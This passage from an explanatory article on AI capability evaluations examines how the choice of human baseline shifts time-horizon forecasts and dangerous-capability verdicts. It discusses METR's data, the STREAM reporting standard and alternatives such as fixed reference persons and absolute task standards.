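An AI with a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months needs 7.2 months to reach 160 hours (about four weeks of work). If people take 2.3 times as long on the tasks as assumed, its horizon is already 92 hours and it needs only 2.9 months.

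The table applies the formula to the factors from earlier sections. It uses Faisal's figure of 3.6 months for the latest doubling time and seven months for the long-run trend.

| Change to the human times | Factor k | Crossing date moves | Shift if D = 3.6 months | Shift if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count failed attempts (highest estimate) | 1.47 | Earlier | 2.0 months | 3.9 months |
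| Correct for unusually fast or slow baseliners | 2.3 | Earlier or later | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Use maintainers instead of contractors (smallest gap) | 5 | Later | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| Use maintainers instead of contractors (largest gap) | 18 | Later | 15 months | 29 months |

METR measured a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, when it combined its expanded task suite with older results for models from before 2023. Using that figure instead of seven months would shorten the shifts in the last column by 8%.

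Other uncertainties cause shifts of a similar size. METR's correction of a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about 1.2 months of progress at the recent pace. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers them by up to 35%, or 2.2 months. The confidence interval Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months of progress, so uncertainty about one model's horizon can matter almost as much as the largest gap between contractors and maintainers.

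*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion of METR's data, estimated when AI would match people on tasks of every length, then repeated the estimate with a stronger human baseline. The horizons changed a great deal, but the estimated date moved only from early to late 2026.

Whether such a shift matters depends on how long the safeguards take to build. A developer that needs six months, and starts eight months before the expected crossing, can still finish in time if the crossing comes two months early. If it comes eight months early, the developer has no time to build them.

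### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the threshold stays at the same number of hours when the human times change. This is correct if the threshold refers to particular people, such as "a month of work by our own engineers". METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, so a developer would need to convert METR's figures before using them. But a developer might choose 160 hours because models with that score on METR's scale had seemed dangerous. Correcting the human times would then rescale the threshold and the horizon together, so the date would not change.

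It also assumes that the AI's passes and failures stay the same. That assumption holds for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. On RE-Bench, however, the average human score sets the pass mark, so using stronger people would both shorten the measured task lengths and raise the pass mark, turning some of the AI's passes into failures.

The doubling time may not stay constant either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. If the first doubling after the original crossing date takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 18-fold change delays the crossing by 12.8 months instead of 15. If each takes 10% longer, the delay is 17.6 months. The growth pattern matters far more over longer periods. According to METR, varying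 it in one forecasting model shifts the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

The factor k can also change over time. The horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google were far shorter than METR's chart implied, and Naam calculates that the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a crossing by about 18 months at the recent pace, but a growing gap would delay it longer. This comparison is rough, and it reflects differences in the kind of work as well as in the people.

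The most serious problem arises when k depends on the length of the task. On METR's four repository issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but the difference was always between 64 and 93 minutes, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. This suggests that contractors spent a roughly fixed amount of time learning the project, though four issues are too few to be sure. If so, that extra time would hardly matter on a month-long task.

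Suppose a contractor takes 20 hours to learn a large project and then works as fast as a maintainer. An AI with a 40-hour horizon in contractor time has a 20-hour horizon in maintainer time, so k is 2. With that k, the formula gives a 3.6-month delay in crossing the 160-hour threshold when the yardstick switches to maintainers. But a task that takes a maintainer 160 hours takes a contractor 180, so at the threshold k is only 1.125 and the true delay is 0.6 months.

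Switching from contractor time to maintainer time also changes the apparent speed of progress. In contractor time, the horizon rises from 40 hours to 180 in 7.8 months, doubling every 3.6 months. In maintainer time, it rises from 20 hours to 160 over the same period, doubling every 2.6 months. Someone who corrected today's horizon to 20 hours but kept the old doubling time would expect it to take 10.8 months to reach 160 hours, instead of 7.8.

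The error could also run in the opposite direction if stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Either way, the relevant k is the one for tasks near the threshold, and researchers have usually timed those tasks least often.

Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may be different for longer tasks. If there is another range near the threshold where difficulty barely rises with human time, AI systems will pass through it quickly, and even a large error in the human times will have little effect on the date they reach the threshold.

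### One AI score and six human scores

Many dangerous-capability tests produce a percentage of correct answers instead of a number of hours. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their reporting standard, STREAM, with an invented biology test. Fifteen experts with eight hours, internet access and ordinary software average 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). A model with additional scaffolding (software that helps it work through the test) averages 52.6%.

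Suppose novices and practiced laboratory technicians also take this test, and three more groups of the same kinds of people take it in two hours without the internet.

| People | Two hours, no internet | AI, at 52.6% | Eight hours, internet and software | AI, at 52.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15% | Ahead | 32% | Ahead |
| Practiced technicians | 38% | Ahead | 56% | Behind |
| Experts | 49% | Ahead | 62% | Behind |

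Extra time and tools change two of the three verdicts. The AI beats all three groups in the short test, so a developer could report that it "outperforms experts". In the longer test it beats only the novices.

Some of these verdicts could be due to chance. If every group has 15 people whose scores vary as much as the experts' do, a difference between the AI and a group must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically clear. The AI's lead is clear over both groups of novices and over the technicians in the short test. Its 4-point lead over the experts in the short test and its 9-point deficit in the long one are both too small to be clear.

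With 60 people per group, a difference of about 7 points would be clear, so the AI's deficit against the experts in the long test would also be clear. With only five people per group, even the AI's 21-point lead over the novices who had eight hours could be luck.

The effect of a small sample depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the developer treats the threshold as crossed unless the AI is clearly worse than the experts in the long test, it has to add safeguards with 15 experts but not with 60. If it waits until the AI is clearly better than the experts, a small sample can postpone the safeguards, because only a very large lead will count as clear. A developer with that second rule has little incentive to recruit more people.

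The verdict also depends on elicitation. In the same invented report, the model scores 47.3% in its standard setup and leads in three of the six comparisons. With extra scaffolding, larger resource limits and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7% and leads in all six. The higher score is most relevant to an attacker who can recognize the best answer, since one who can't would get something closer to the average.

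### Which way do the errors point?

A human baseline can be too low or too high, and the two errors have different consequences.

| Choice in the study | Effect on the result | The warning comes |
|---|---|---|
| People are unprepared, poorly motivated or short of time on a scored test | AI looks more capable | Too early |
| People new to a project set the times for work that insiders normally do | Time horizon is too long | Too early |
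| Researchers drop failed attempts by people who would have finished slowly | Time horizon is too short | Too late |
| Researchers use champions when less skill is enough for harm | AI looks too weak to matter | Too late |
| An uplift trial's control group lacks its ordinary tools | Uplift looks larger | Too early |
| Control participants secretly use AI | Uplift looks smaller | Too late |

The first row shows the error that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary restrictions that get in the way of legitimate biologists, and it may make developers take the next warning less seriously.

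Using experts as the baseline can delay a warning by more than a year. Suppose an AI could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure once it scores 40% on the biology test, and that scores rise by 10 points every six months. An alarm set at the experts' score of 62% would come about 13 months late. The delay comes from choosing experts as the standard, so testing them more carefully wouldn't fix it.

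For uplift, the control group is the yardstick. Suppose 40% of novices succeed with AI, 30% succeed with the internet and 10% succeed with neither. The uplift is 10 points over the internet and 30 points over no aids. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical report, the developer moves a model to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. These include a novice uplift of at least 30 points and a score above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks. Using a control group without the internet and badly prepared experts could therefore meet two of the three required conditions, even if the model had not changed.

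METR's recorded human times contain two errors that may partly cancel out. The contractors lack context, which lengthens the times, and dropping their failed attempts shortens them. This cancellation isn't reliable because the size of each effect varies with task length. The two could cancel on one-hour tasks and leave a large error on 40-hour tasks.

### What does STREAM require developers to report?

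Readers need details about the people and the test to judge the direction of an error. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM's rules for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The rules give partial credit for meeting a minimum standard and full credit for further details.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
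|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Number and qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them |
| Human results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty and a reason for the choice of statistics |
| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated and how long they typically spent on a question |
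| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, a defense of the alternative and its main uncertainties |
| Conclusions about risk | What evidence would have changed them | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

Developers must also disclose important differences between the human and AI tests and anything about recruitment that could bias the sample. These details must appear in the model report even if another organization ran the baseline, so readers don't have to look up an old paper to find out who the experts were.

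STREAM also requires a prediction of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for a model whose weights the developer will release. Full credit requires a tentative date for the next important threshold. Developers could use the date-shift formula to report how far a different human baseline would move that date.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe 15 experts perfectly and get full credit for the baseline, even if the threshold concerned novices. The baseline rules also don't require a second group of people, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the verdict depends on the yardstick has to ask for more than STREAM requires.

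### Fix one reference person in advance

A developer can leave less to argue about by choosing one reference person before it sees any results. That person might be "a molecular biology graduate with two years of laboratory experience, given eight hours and internet access but no AI". The developer then holds every new model to the same standard and can't switch to a more skilled person after an alarming score.

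METR's time horizon comes close to this. METR says its baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. One of the original study's authors writes that the most important thing about its rules for human times was to apply them consistently. Consistency protects the trend, but a crossing date is still wrong by D·log₂(k).

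The greatest weakness of choosing the yardstick in advance is that a developer that would prefer a late warning can still choose a human champion. Even an honest choice can go out of date if the likely attackers change or ordinary tools improve.

A reviewer should therefore ask why the reference person's level of ability matters for the harm in question, as well as whether the developer chose that person in advance. An outside body should hold a dated record of the choice. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, before running the evaluations, the developer gives its criteria to the British and American government institutes that test AI. If the reference person later changes, the developer should score at least one model against both the old and new standards, so that readers can separate the effect of the change from real progress.

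### Report a range across several groups

The six-way comparison above is an example of the second approach. It shows which verdicts hold for everyone and which depend on the people or their conditions. For instance, the AI beats novices under both conditions, so a reader who cares only about novices can ignore the disagreement about experts.

The range can easily be too wide to guide a decision. An AI with a 40-hour horizon could cross the 160-hour threshold in 3 months if people really take 2.3 times as long, or in 22 months if they take one-eighteenth as long. A developer could use the first date to ask for money and the second to delay building safeguards. Testing several groups also costs more, and splitting a fixed budget among them makes each result less precise.

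A range works better if the developer decides in advance which dates in it trigger which actions. The developer could start building safeguards at the earliest plausible date and require them by the date for the most relevant group. The range should exclude some groups, such as champions when the concern is help for novices.

Reviewers should ask which group's results the decision depends on, and they should see every group's results on the same tasks, with the sample size and the confidence interval for the difference from the AI. If a forecast gives a range of dates, they also need the factor k used for each end of the range and evidence that it applies to tasks near the threshold. The 18-fold gap comes from a five-minute task, so it is weak evidence for adding 15 months to a forecast about month-long projects.

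### Use an absolute task standard

A threshold can avoid human comparisons by naming something the AI must do, such as taking over a well-defended test network without help. AISI's cyber ranges work this way. If the AI completes the attack, it makes no difference whether a person would have needed a day or a month.

Written tests can have absolute standards too. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of eight biosecurity experts who agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. All three of the invented model's scores, from 47.3% to 63.7%, fall in the moderate band, so the verdict no longer changes with the human sample or even the elicitation. But it still depends on the panel, since the model's best score would have been highly concerning if the experts had set the upper cutoff at 60%.

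Researchers can also track progress without measuring it in human hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability from its passes and failures, on a scale with no natural unit. After they rescaled their estimates to match METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. But a score on such a scale has no practical meaning until someone connects it to tasks that matter.

An absolute standard is hard to interpret if nobody knows what people can already do with a search engine. Whoever sets the standard also has to decide which tasks indicate danger, and may rely on an untested guess about how well people can do them. Comparing a model only with earlier models lets small gains add up unnoticed, a problem McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting".

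Removing people from the definition doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from Anthropic's policy and METR's public report that the company appeared to have already met its acceleration threshold. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold four days after Cotra's conclusion.

For an absolute standard, a reviewer should ask who chose the tasks and the pass mark, when they chose them, and how success would lead to harm. McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons for having no human baseline. A baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative because people find the task trivial or weaker models already far exceed the experts. A developer that gives the first reason could still time people on a harmless version of the task. If it gives the second, it should provide the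 earlier human results and the conditions under which those people worked.
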